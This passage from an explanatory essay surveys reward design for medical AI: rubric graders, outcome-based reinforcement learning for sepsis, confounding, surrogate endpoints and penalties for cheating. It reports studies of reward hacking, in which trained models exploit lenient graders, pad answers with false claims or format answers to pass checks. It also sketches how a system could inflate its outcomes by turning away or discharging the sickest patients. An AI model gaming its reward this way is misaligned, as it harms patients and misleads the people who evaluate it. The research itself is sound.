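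The counts also show that a grader can often agree with doctors and still be a poor source of reward. GPT-4.1 agreed with any one clinician 78.5% of the time on average, slightly more often than the two clinicians agreed with each other (75.4%). Yet it accepted 246 (55%) of the 451 answers that both clinicians called inaccurate, and a system trained on this criterion would have been rewarded for them. Overall agreement was still high because most answers were accurate and the grader usually accepted those.

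Having more doctors label each answer would help, since a group's majority view is usually more accurate than the average member's. It would also cost more and would not correct errors that most doctors share.

### The guidelines behind the criteria

Kaul and Khurshid found that guidelines or similar documents support most of the criteria clinicians wrote for HealthBench Professional. In theory, clinicians also draw on what they have seen at the bedside and everything else they know. The study set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting, then used a language model to search for a supporting passage in such a document for each of the other 985, and the results were checked by hand. The model found support for 881, or 89%, which Kaul and Khurshid lowered to 86% to allow for errors. For 67 criteria the document contained nothing relevant, and for 28 it contradicted the criterion.

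Large studies from 2003 and 2012 estimated that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that doctors given an abstract grading task may defer to documents instead of conveying their full expertise. Kaul and Khurshid also cite a 2022 study in which doctors followed guidelines less often when treating their own relatives, possibly because they personalised the treatment more.

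However, one percentage measures the share of criteria that a document supports, and the other measures the share of recommended care that patients received. Some of the gap consists of mistakes, because doctors forget, run out of time and fall behind the evidence, as Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge. Where doctors made mistakes, a rubric is a better training target than a copy of what they prescribed. The gap is evidence against using rubrics only where doctors had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

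One of their examples illustrates such a reason. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen feet, low potassium and trouble taking all her pills. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling. She was also taking furosemide, which removes fluid but lowers potassium, and a potassium supplement. Doctors call this a *prescribing cascade*, in which someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribes another drug to treat it. Her doctor replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide, switched another drug to a once-daily form and added no other drugs.

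OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs for the same patient, and described this plan as guideline-directed. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the cascade. ChatGPT for Clinicians still recommended stopping diltiazem because it can worsen her type of heart failure, but did not identify the drug as the cause of her swelling. It also warned against aggressive increases in furosemide.

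In another case, a woman's repeated inflammation of the pancreas cleared up after her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. When Kaul and Khurshid gave Google's Gemini the drug's official label and asked it to check a proposed answer, it confirmed that ivacaftor would be ineffective. Labels list approved uses, but in some fields 30 to 80% of prescribing is for other uses. When Gemini also had the published case report, it chose the right answer, and it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose illness was caused by alcohol.

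Kaul and Khurshid use both examples to support their case for training on outcomes, but each is a single case, chosen because a published report contradicted the standard source. The examples are also stronger evidence against treating documents as the truth than against clinicians' judgement, since a clinician found the better treatment in each case. A physician who knew about the cascade could have written "reduces furosemide" into a rubric.

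### Answers that satisfy the grader

Training rewards a model for exploiting any weakness in the grader or the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two kinds of weakness in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts with machine-written rubrics, using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, for one version and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics as a check.

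The researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met, and measured the share that all three checking models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

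Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to replies that met only half of a requirement, for example by saying to stop ibuprofen without explaining the risk to the kidneys. They also credited points that a reply only implied and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones.

A stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with answers from the untrained model. The checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

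| Quality, judged without the rubric (1 to 7) | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. HealthBench's physician-written criteria put less weight on presence (76.1%) and more on absence (22.5%), but the judges' preferences reversed in the same way when the researchers repeated the comparison there.

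The judges were also AI models, and each version was trained only once, so the study doesn't show that doctors would prefer the untrained model. The evidence that false claims increased is stronger, and Baichuan reports a similar problem with its previous model, Baichuan-M2. Training on rubrics led that model to write wordy answers, often use defensive templates and invent details. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also studies this kind of reward hacking in medical models, warns that its trained models should not give medical advice.

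Baichuan's remedy is to keep updating the scoring criteria and to check facts separately. Software looks for answers that score well despite a hidden fault and drafts new criteria against them. Human experts review the drafts. The team adds a criterion only if the model often violates it, and retires it once the violations stop. A separate fact checker splits each answer into single claims, looks them up in medical sources and penalises those it can't support. It merges repeated claims and gives more weight to those central to the answer, because a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by padding its answers. For example, adding 10 trivial true claims to an answer with 2 false claims in 10 would halve the share of false claims.

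The strength of the penalty depends on the rubric score. It is almost zero below 0.75 and almost full above 0.95, so that the model learns to reason before it learns to be careful. A higher rubric score can therefore lower the total reward. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims are unsupported, the total reward is about 0.75 at a rubric score of 0.75 and 0.65 at a rubric score of 0.95. A model that can't yet reduce that share would get the highest reward at a mediocre rubric score of about 0.8. That may be acceptable as a temporary stage in training, but a team that adopts the formula should check that its model moves beyond it.

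Another warning sign doesn't require outside graders. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three checking models, whereas the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. The method can show when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

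### Whether approval predicts benefit

Approval would still be a good target if the advice that clinicians accept usually led to better health. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers rarely record both clinicians' approval and patients' health outcomes. Of the 789 published treatment-related evaluations of language models that Kaul and Khurshid examined, 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the standard of correctness, and only 51 used the results of real treatment.

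In Guo and colleagues' study of heart patients, the system's recommendations closely resembled the doctors' prescriptions for patients who survived, but much less so for those who died. Patients may do better when their doctors prescribe what the system would recommend, but confounding by indication could produce the whole pattern even if following the system would have saved nobody. Patients close to death often receive unusual drugs in quick succession, and those prescriptions would be harder for any model to match.

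Counting accepted suggestions has the same weakness. Doctors are more likely to accept a standard recommendation for a straightforward case, and patients with straightforward cases tend to recover. Patients whose doctors accepted the advice would then do better even if the advice made no difference. Clinicians' judgement can also add little. In the care management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors' review corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

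A hospital could test more clearly whether approval predicts benefit by asking doctors to record whether they approve of each suggestion before treatment, then deciding at random whether to show it to the treating team. If approval does predict benefit, showing a suggestion should help patients more when the doctors approved of it than when they did not. The comparison would also reveal any suggestions that improved patients' health even though doctors disliked them. Training on approval would have taught the system to stop making those suggestions.

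## Training on measured health outcomes

A system trained on what happened to patients after treatment can earn reward for a recommendation that doctors dislike, because the reward depends on the result and not on anyone's opinion of the advice.

Kaul and Khurshid make the clearest recent case for training on measured health outcomes. They argue that treatment is the purpose of medicine, so a diagnosis or forecast is worth having only if it leads to better treatment. Doctors have sometimes overestimated how much a diagnosis improves treatment. Randomised trials showed that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer was less worthwhile than expected. Similarly, software that finds as many growths as possible during a colonoscopy may not help patients most, because some growths would never have caused harm.

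Their second argument is that only training on outcomes lets a system outperform the doctors it learns from. Suppose half of all doctors treat an illness with drug A, which cures 80% of patients, and half with drug B, which cures 60%. A system that copies these doctors cures 70%. A panel of the same doctors would split evenly between the two drugs when grading recommendations. A system trained on cures can learn to recommend A every time and cure 80%.

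Kaul and Khurshid compare training on measured outcomes with residency, when new doctors learn by seeing what happens to their patients. They want medical AI to eventually help write clinical guidelines instead of only reading them. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) likewise write that reinforcement learning can surpass flawed clinical practice "in theory". But a system that learns from records can compare only treatments that doctors have already tried, and confounding by indication can distort the comparison.

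### One decision with one result

Outcome training is simplest when a patient gets one treatment and a test soon shows whether it worked. Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence*, used a European registry of patients with *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. They kept 38,049 patients and 23 treatments, each a combination of drugs, doses and duration that at least 500 patients had received. The reward was +1 if the treatment cleared the infection and −1 if it did not. A neural network took 77 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as age band, region and drug allergies, and learned to estimate the reward for each treatment. The system recommends the treatment with the highest estimated reward.

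Treatment succeeded in 94.1% of the 2,988 patients whose doctor had happened to choose the treatment the system recommended, and in 88.1% of the other 35,061. In a separate set of patients, the success rates were 92.8% and 87.4%, but only 128 people in that set had received the recommended treatment.

These gaps do not show that following the system would cure six more patients in every hundred, because doctors who chose the recommended drugs may also have worked where antibiotic resistance was less common, or explained better how to take the tablets. Higgins and colleagues say that the study does not necessarily show that AI is superior to clinicians, and that its conclusions need a prospective test.

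### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is harder because each patient needs a series of decisions. It has become a popular problem for outcome training, and most systems choose among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses described earlier.

The simplest approach is to give a reward only at the end. The best-known system to do this is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 and explained further in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after sepsis began and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards.

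The algorithm passes this reward back through the patient's stay. Suppose that 80% of patients in state B survive if they get the best available dose. State B is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A dose that moves a patient from state A to state B is worth 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, because the algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step. In general, the value *Q* of giving dose *a* in state *s* is

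*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × average of [max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is any immediate reward, γ is 0.99, the average covers the states *s*′ that may follow, and the maximum covers the doses available there.

A reward for survival is close to what the team wants, but an algorithm learns from it slowly. It is hard to divide credit among all the doses in a stay, and survival also depends on how sick the patient was, so a patient may survive poor treatment or die despite good treatment.

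Other researchers therefore add a reward at every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used two signs of how the patient is doing. One is the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 (none) to 24. The other is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for each step is

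*r* = *C*₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] + *C*₁ × (change in SOFA) + *C*₂ × tanh(change in lactate),

where tanh is a function that flattens out at −1 and 1, so that one extreme reading cannot dominate. Survival adds 15 at the end and death subtracts 15. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, give the weights as −0.025, −0.125 and −2. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 and lactate falls by one unit, the step earns 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77.

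The system gets feedback within hours, but the reward's weights contain medical judgements that are easy to miss. A one-unit fall in lactate adds as much reward as a 12-point fall in the SOFA score, which is half the scale. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar reward with a weight of −1 on the change in SOFA, so the same fall in lactate is worth about 1.5 SOFA points. The two rewards could favour different doses for the same patient.

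Raghu and colleagues kept the step rewards small so that they would not outweigh the reward for survival. But because the lactate reward flattens out for large changes, the system can make a net gain when lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. If lactate jumps by four units in one step, the system loses 2.00. If it then falls by one unit in each of the next four steps, the system gains 6.09. The net gain is 4.09, over a quarter of the reward for survival.

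The SOFA score also depends partly on the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cardiovascular part of the score is based on vasopressor dose. Under the original scoring rules, a high dose scores 4 points and low blood pressure without the drug scores 1, so stopping the drug can improve the score by 3 points while the patient's blood pressure drops.

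A third reward uses a forecast of death. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a network to predict from a patient's current measurements the probability *f* that the patient would die. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one step to the next:

*r* = log[*f* / (1 − *f*)] − log[*f*′ / (1 − *f*′)],

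where *f*′ is the new prediction. A fall in risk from 20% to 10% earns 0.81. This reward combines dozens of measurements without anyone having to set weights by hand, but log-odds are not lives. Consider a treatment that moves a patient with a 20% risk to 2% half the time and to 50% the other half. It earns an average of +0.56, although the average risk rises from 20% to 26%.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that step rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The step reward must take the form

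γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is any score for the patient's state, and the team must add it to the original reward. Whatever the system gains by reaching a better state, it loses again by leaving it, so round trips earn nothing. Riachi and colleagues note that neither the SOFA and lactate reward nor the one based on predicted risk meets this condition. The second comes close, since its gains and losses cancel out, but Peng and colleagues used it in place of a reward for survival.

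In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) kept survival as the goal and gave the algorithm more information about it. A separate model estimates the hazard *h*, the chance of dying in the next hour given the patient's state and treatment. The probability of surviving the stay is the product of (1 − *h*) over all its hours. For instance, a patient with a steady hazard of 1% an hour has a 79% chance of surviving a day.

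Nanayakkara compared this method with an ordinary reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary method gave a median value above 0.75 to patients in the 24 hours before they died. The hazard method separated these patients from survivors much more clearly, but it depends on the accuracy of the hazard model. Nanayakkara does not claim that the resulting policy treats patients better than clinicians do.

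### Rewards written by a language model

Designing a reward by hand for every disease takes a lot of work. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) had language models do much of it. A language model picks the measurements that matter for a disease, and clinicians check its choices. It then writes several candidate rewards as computer code. Each has the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of the dose),

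where Φ is higher when the measurements are closer to normal. Old measurements count for less, and so do improvements late in the stay. The last term discourages heavy treatment that achieves nothing extra.

Xu and colleagues used mortality to choose among candidate rewards, but did not include it in the rewards themselves. They preferred candidates that gave higher totals to patients who had survived with stable SOFA scores. They argue that training directly on death leads to superstitious learning, because survival in intensive care depends so much on luck and on how ill the patient was.

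They tested the method on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. The table shows each policy's estimated score, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival only (±100) | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained on physiology only | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Trained on both | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
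| Trained on a reward written by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The policy trained on survival did worst of the trained policies in the first two tasks. But the policies were scored on another reward, written by a different language model, rather than on deaths. That reward probably measures physiology too, which would favour policies trained on physiology. The results are therefore good evidence that step rewards help a system learn what they measure, but weak evidence that using them would reduce deaths. In sepsis, the automated reward was only slightly ahead of the plain SOFA score, with overlapping confidence intervals, and in dialysis all the trained policies scored about the same.

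Older rewards remain common. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives its reward from clinical notes and uses death at the end of the stay and the SOFA and lactate reward as standard comparisons. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) combines the two older approaches, using SOFA and lactate to help rule out poor doses and then survival to choose among the rest.

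### Why treated patients can die more often

Confounding by indication affects all these rewards. In the following invented example, doctors give a treatment to most patients with severe illness but few with mild illness.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
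| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. A system without data on severity would learn to withhold the treatment. If doctors followed its advice, 60 of these 200 patients would die, compared with 51 under the doctors' own choices and 45 if everyone received the treatment.

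Researchers can correct for differences in severity between treated and untreated patients if the records include severity. One method compares death rates among patients of the same severity, then averages them according to each group's share of all patients. In an example where half of the patients have severe illness and half have mild illness, the death rate for severe patients is 40% with treatment and 50% without it, and the rate for mild patients is 5% with treatment and 10% without it. Treating everyone would give a death rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

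Another method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. They treated only 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts as 5. The weighted total is 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45 deaths out of 200 patients, or 22.5% again. The calculation is the same for real records, but they contain dozens of variables, so a model has to estimate the chance of each treatment.

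This bias has appeared in real systems. Peng and colleagues built one policy that found the 300 past patients most similar to the current one and copied the treatment of those who survived. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as the clinicians did, probably because many of the survivors had been healthier and needed less. Riachi and colleagues cite a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because they were more likely to get intensive care. A reward based on that model's predictions would make an untreated patient with asthma appear to be at low risk.

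No adjustment can correct for a factor that the records leave out. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation in which Michael Oberst and David Sontag trained a sepsis policy on 1,000 simulated patients, with blood sugar and diabetes status hidden. In one case, the policy stopped treating a patient whose visible measurements were normal but whose blood sugar was dangerously low. Standard methods predicted excellent results for this policy, but it did badly when the researchers ran it in the simulator. Doctors also act on information that isn't in the record, such as how a patient looks.

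Kaul and Khurshid propose training on large collections of patient records and testing on randomised experiments. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so severity cannot bias the comparison. A team could check the treatment effects its system predicts against the results of completed trials. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials can be too small, lose patients or exclude the kind of people doctors usually see. Where no trial exists, they suggest analysing records as if they came from one, with the same rules for who qualifies and when follow-up starts. This prevents some errors, but not the bias that arises when the records omit severity.

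### Valuing a policy from past records

Before any trial, researchers estimate a new policy's results from the records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement. The usual method, *importance sampling*, extends the weighting in the example above to a series of decisions. Each patient's result gets the weight

ρ = product over all steps of [π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_doctors(*a* | *s*)],

where the top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it. The weighted average of the results estimates how well the new policy would do.

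The share of patients whose records match the new policy shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. A sepsis record covering 72 hours contains 18 four-hour decisions. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors choose that dose 80% of the time. All 18 decisions match in only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients, and each of those patients has a weight of about 56. If doctors choose it half the time, only one patient in 262,144 matches, and Nanayakkara's data include 18,472 patients.

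Researchers can make the estimate less variable in several ways. They can divide by the sum of the weights, which reduces the influence of a few patients but introduces some bias. They can also build a model of how patients respond and use it to predict the policy's results, though the model may be wrong about treatments that are rare in its data. A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct its errors. It is unbiased if either the response model or the estimate of doctors' behaviour is accurate. Peng and colleagues admit that they could not guarantee the accuracy of either one.

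Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, concluded that all of these estimators are unreliable for sepsis. One reason, given in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), is that a policy that never treated critically ill patients could score very well. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the records contain little evidence of what happens without treatment.

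For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are critical. Half of the critical patients and 5% of the others die, so the overall death rate is 9.5%. If doctors leave a critical patient untreated 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the records contain no untreated critical patients. Every critical patient then gets a weight of zero, and the estimated death rate for a policy of leaving them untreated is 5%, so a lethal policy appears to cut deaths almost in half.

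Riachi and colleagues found a similarly absurd result in a 2019 study of blood tests. The study's evaluation method estimated that ordering each test at random, with a probability of 1%, would yield more information than the doctors' orders, even though the doctors ordered tests more often.

Some studies use a simpler argument. They plot death rates against the difference between the dose patients received and the dose the system recommends, and deaths are usually lowest where the two agree. But Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve from a policy that recommends no treatment and from one that chooses at random. Patients on high doses tend to be sicker, so any policy that recommends low doses will seem to agree with the doctors whose patients lived. The results for the *H. pylori* system and for the heart patients studied by Guo and colleagues come from the same kind of comparison.

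Raghu and colleagues found that a sepsis policy trained on the SOFA and lactate reward recommended lower doses for the most severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the training data included many very sick patients who had poor outcomes under the reward after aggressive treatment, and almost none who went without it, so the algorithm could not learn that withholding treatment would be worse. The AI Clinician, by contrast, recommended vasopressors more often than doctors used them (30% of cases versus 17%). Riachi and colleagues mention clinical literature in favour of earlier vasopressors, but say that someone would have to examine the individual cases to rule out an error caused by sparse data.

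The main safeguard is to keep the system close to what doctors do. Peng and colleagues barred one of their policies from recommending any dose that doctors had chosen for fewer than 1% of similar patients. This makes the policy's recommendations safer and easier to evaluate, but it also limits how far the system can surpass doctors. Even so, where doctors disagree as much as they do about sepsis, choosing well among their existing practices could still save many lives. An easy additional check is to run the evaluation on policies known to be bad, such as never treating anyone. If those score well, the team should not trust its own policy's score either. A policy that passes this check still needs a prospective trial.

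### Late, rare and missing outcomes

Deaths are rare even in intensive care. In Nanayakkara's data, 1,828 patients died, about one in ten, but only 0.07% of the 2.6 million recorded patient-hours ended in death. Distinguishing a 10% death rate from a 9% one takes roughly 13,500 patients in each group, and a sepsis system has to compare 25 doses across many different patient states.

Small samples are especially risky because the algorithm picks the dose with the highest estimated value. Suppose only three patients in the same clinical state received an unusual dose, and its true survival rate is 70%. All three would survive by chance about a third of the time, making the dose look perfect. Limiting the system to common doses helps here too, as does pooling data across hospitals.

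Measuring an outcome later makes it more meaningful but harder to connect to a decision. Xu and colleagues counted only deaths in intensive care when they trained their comparison policies. They argued that a system should not be held responsible for a death 60 days after discharge, and that penalising it for one might make it too cautious. Nanayakkara points out that survivors of intensive care have a high risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy, so treating all discharges as equal successes loses important information. Both points are fair, so it seems worth measuring early and late deaths separately before choosing a cut-off.

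Some harms never enter the records. A reward of +100 for survival is the same whether the patient goes back to work or can no longer walk to the bathroom. A patient who has a bleed at home and goes to another hospital may look like a success in the first hospital's data. Patient-reported outcomes can fill some of these gaps.

Choosing which patients to include can also leave harms out of the data. Higgins and colleagues trained their *H. pylori* system only on patients who had completed their treatment, so a regimen that made many patients give up would look better than it is. Counting everyone who started the treatment would avoid this.

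A system that decides what to measure could create gaps in the outcome data. Riachi and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for good test results might stop ordering blood tests for a patient whose infection is getting worse. A fixed schedule of tests, outside the system's control, would prevent that.

Kaul and Khurshid concede that most medical databases are still too fragmented and hard to access for large-scale AI training. They recommend a gradual shift that could take years, and point to new collections such as CRITICAL, which follows about 400,000 critical-care patients before, during and after their stay. They respond to privacy objections by arguing that developers already train medical models on sensitive patient data, and that treatment effects concern groups more than individuals.

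### When a surrogate misleads

Using surrogate endpoints could avoid the delay, but they can fail, and in medicine their failure has done great harm to patients. By the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed this would save lives.

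The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. It enrolled patients whose extra beats had responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they had improved the surrogate measure, extra beats.

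The extra beats did predict death, but they were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms of their own. In general,

effect on survival = effect through the surrogate + effect by every other route,

and a system trained on the surrogate learns only about the first term. An AI system rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have recommended these drugs with confidence, and more data would have made it more confident.

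The step rewards for sepsis carry the same risk, since a dose can lower lactate or the SOFA score without helping the patient to live. So do some rewards for drug dosing. Riachi and colleagues describe two systems for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the reward

*r* = 2 / (1 + e^(60 − *x*)) − 2 / (1 + e^(100 − *x*)) − 1,

where *x* is the time in seconds that a blood sample takes to clot in a standard test. The reward is close to 1 between 60 and 100 seconds and drops quickly to −1 outside that range. It arrives with every blood test and it is what doctors aim for, but it contains nothing about whether the patient had a clot or a bleed.

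Surrogates can still be good training targets when trials have shown, for the same kind of treatment, that improving the surrogate also improves the outcome. The amount of HIV in the blood is a well-supported example. Where such evidence is missing, a team can train on the surrogate and use deaths as a check, much as Xu and colleagues did when they selected their rewards. That check depends on a reliable comparison. Among untreated patients, fewer extra heartbeats went with longer survival, so a check against old records would have supported the surrogate that CAST discredited.

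### How people game outcome measures

Flattery has no effect on recorded deaths, but people can still influence an outcome measure by changing which patients it counts. From the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In New York the adjusted rate fell by about 40% within a few years, which supporters took as proof that publication worked.

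Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania in 1996, 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided this selection effect by studying all older patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. They found that the reports shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes, particularly for the sickest.

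Hospitals can also change the risk adjustment. From October 2012, Medicare cut its payments to hospitals where more patients than expected returned within 30 days after treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Recorded readmissions fell, but Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) found that about half of the apparent fall came from a change in billing rules that let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. The extra diagnoses made patients look sicker, which raised the expected number of readmissions. This was mostly a change in paperwork and not deliberate gaming, but a system that helped to write the records could learn to make patients look sicker in the same way.

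A more serious worry is that hospitals avoided readmitting patients who needed to return. Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 Medicare patients with heart failure and found that readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) also examined Medicare data and found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme and that the trend did not change when it started. The penalties may therefore not have caused the extra deaths. Either way, the figures show that readmissions can fall while more patients die, because a patient who dies at home is not readmitted.

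Whether an AI system can improve its measured outcomes by selecting patients depends on what it controls. A system that only sets doses cannot choose its patients, but one that recommends surgery can raise its success rate by rejecting difficult cases. One that advises on discharge can reduce the number of deaths recorded in intensive care by moving dying patients out. The discharge problem is a strong argument for using the 90-day measure instead of deaths in intensive care, even though the 90-day measure is noisier.

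Most of these tricks fail if the team decides which patients to count before the system makes any decision. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm to the sickest patients because they counted everyone with a heart attack. The reward for a surgical recommender should likewise depend on whether each patient it assesses survives to a fixed date, including those it advises against surgery, and deaths should count wherever they occur. The risk adjustment should use only diagnoses recorded before the system became involved.

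## Combining signals and setting limits

Each kind of signal leaves out something that matters, so development teams often want to use several. A team can add the signals together, raise one while forbidding certain actions, use different signals for the content and manner of a reply, or use approval only to choose between options that are already medically sound.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a number and adds up the results. The system in *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy*, a study of throat cancer, learned to maximise a weighted sum of outcomes such as survival and toxicity. It made three decisions for each patient: whether to start with chemotherapy, whether to add chemotherapy to radiotherapy, and whether to operate on the neck. The sepsis rewards that combine lactate, organ failure and survival are also weighted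 sums.

For the four replies to a cough, a team could use

reward = approval + *w* × health,

where *w* is the number of approval points that one unit of health is worth. The symptom plan earns 85 + *w* and the unneeded antibiotic 91 − *w*, so the symptom plan wins only if *w* is above 3.

That threshold assumes accurate health data. Records may miss side effects that another clinic treats, and they would hardly ever link one prescription to a resistant infection in someone else. If the records capture only a fifth of the antibiotic's harm, its recorded effect is −0.2 instead of −1, and *w* must exceed 5.

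| Weight *w* | Symptom plan | Antibiotic, all harm recorded | Antibiotic, a fifth recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 89 | 90.6 |
| 4 | 89 | 87 | 90.2 |
| 6 | 91 | 85 | 89.8 |

A weight of 4 therefore gives the right answer with complete records and the wrong one with poor records. Raising the weight would fix this error, but not every error. If the records counted coughs that would have cleared up anyway as successes for the antibiotic and listed its effect as +1, the same as the symptom plan's, the antibiotic would score higher at any weight.

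A weighted sum also assumes that a fixed gain on one measure always makes up for a given loss on another. Suppose three painkillers are scored for pain relief and alertness. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. A patient who needs some of each would choose the third. But if the two weights add up to 1, the third drug's total is always 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more, so no weighting selects the third.

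Zhao wants researchers to treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the study has found a problem with the goal, not the best treatment. In the cough example, a system that purely maximises the reward gives everyone the antibiotic at *w* = 2.9 and nobody the antibiotic at *w* = 3.1. A team with a weight near 3 has not decided how much health matters compared with approval, and collecting more training data will not resolve that. A drift penalty can hide the problem. At *b* = 2, the same change in weight lowers the share of patients given the antibiotic only from 27% to 23%.

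### Penalties for known faults

Developers can also add penalties for specific kinds of cheating. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on medical exam questions. Their models had to write out their reasoning in a marked section and then choose an answer. Earlier research had found that models trained only on correct answers sometimes put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or reasoned outside the section. The new reward was

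1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × premature answer − 0.3 × wrong layout.

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer in any other format. Software detects premature answers by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The layout penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

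The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 questions. They tested each on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 health questions from another collection. "Hacking" in the table means breaking either of the two format rules.

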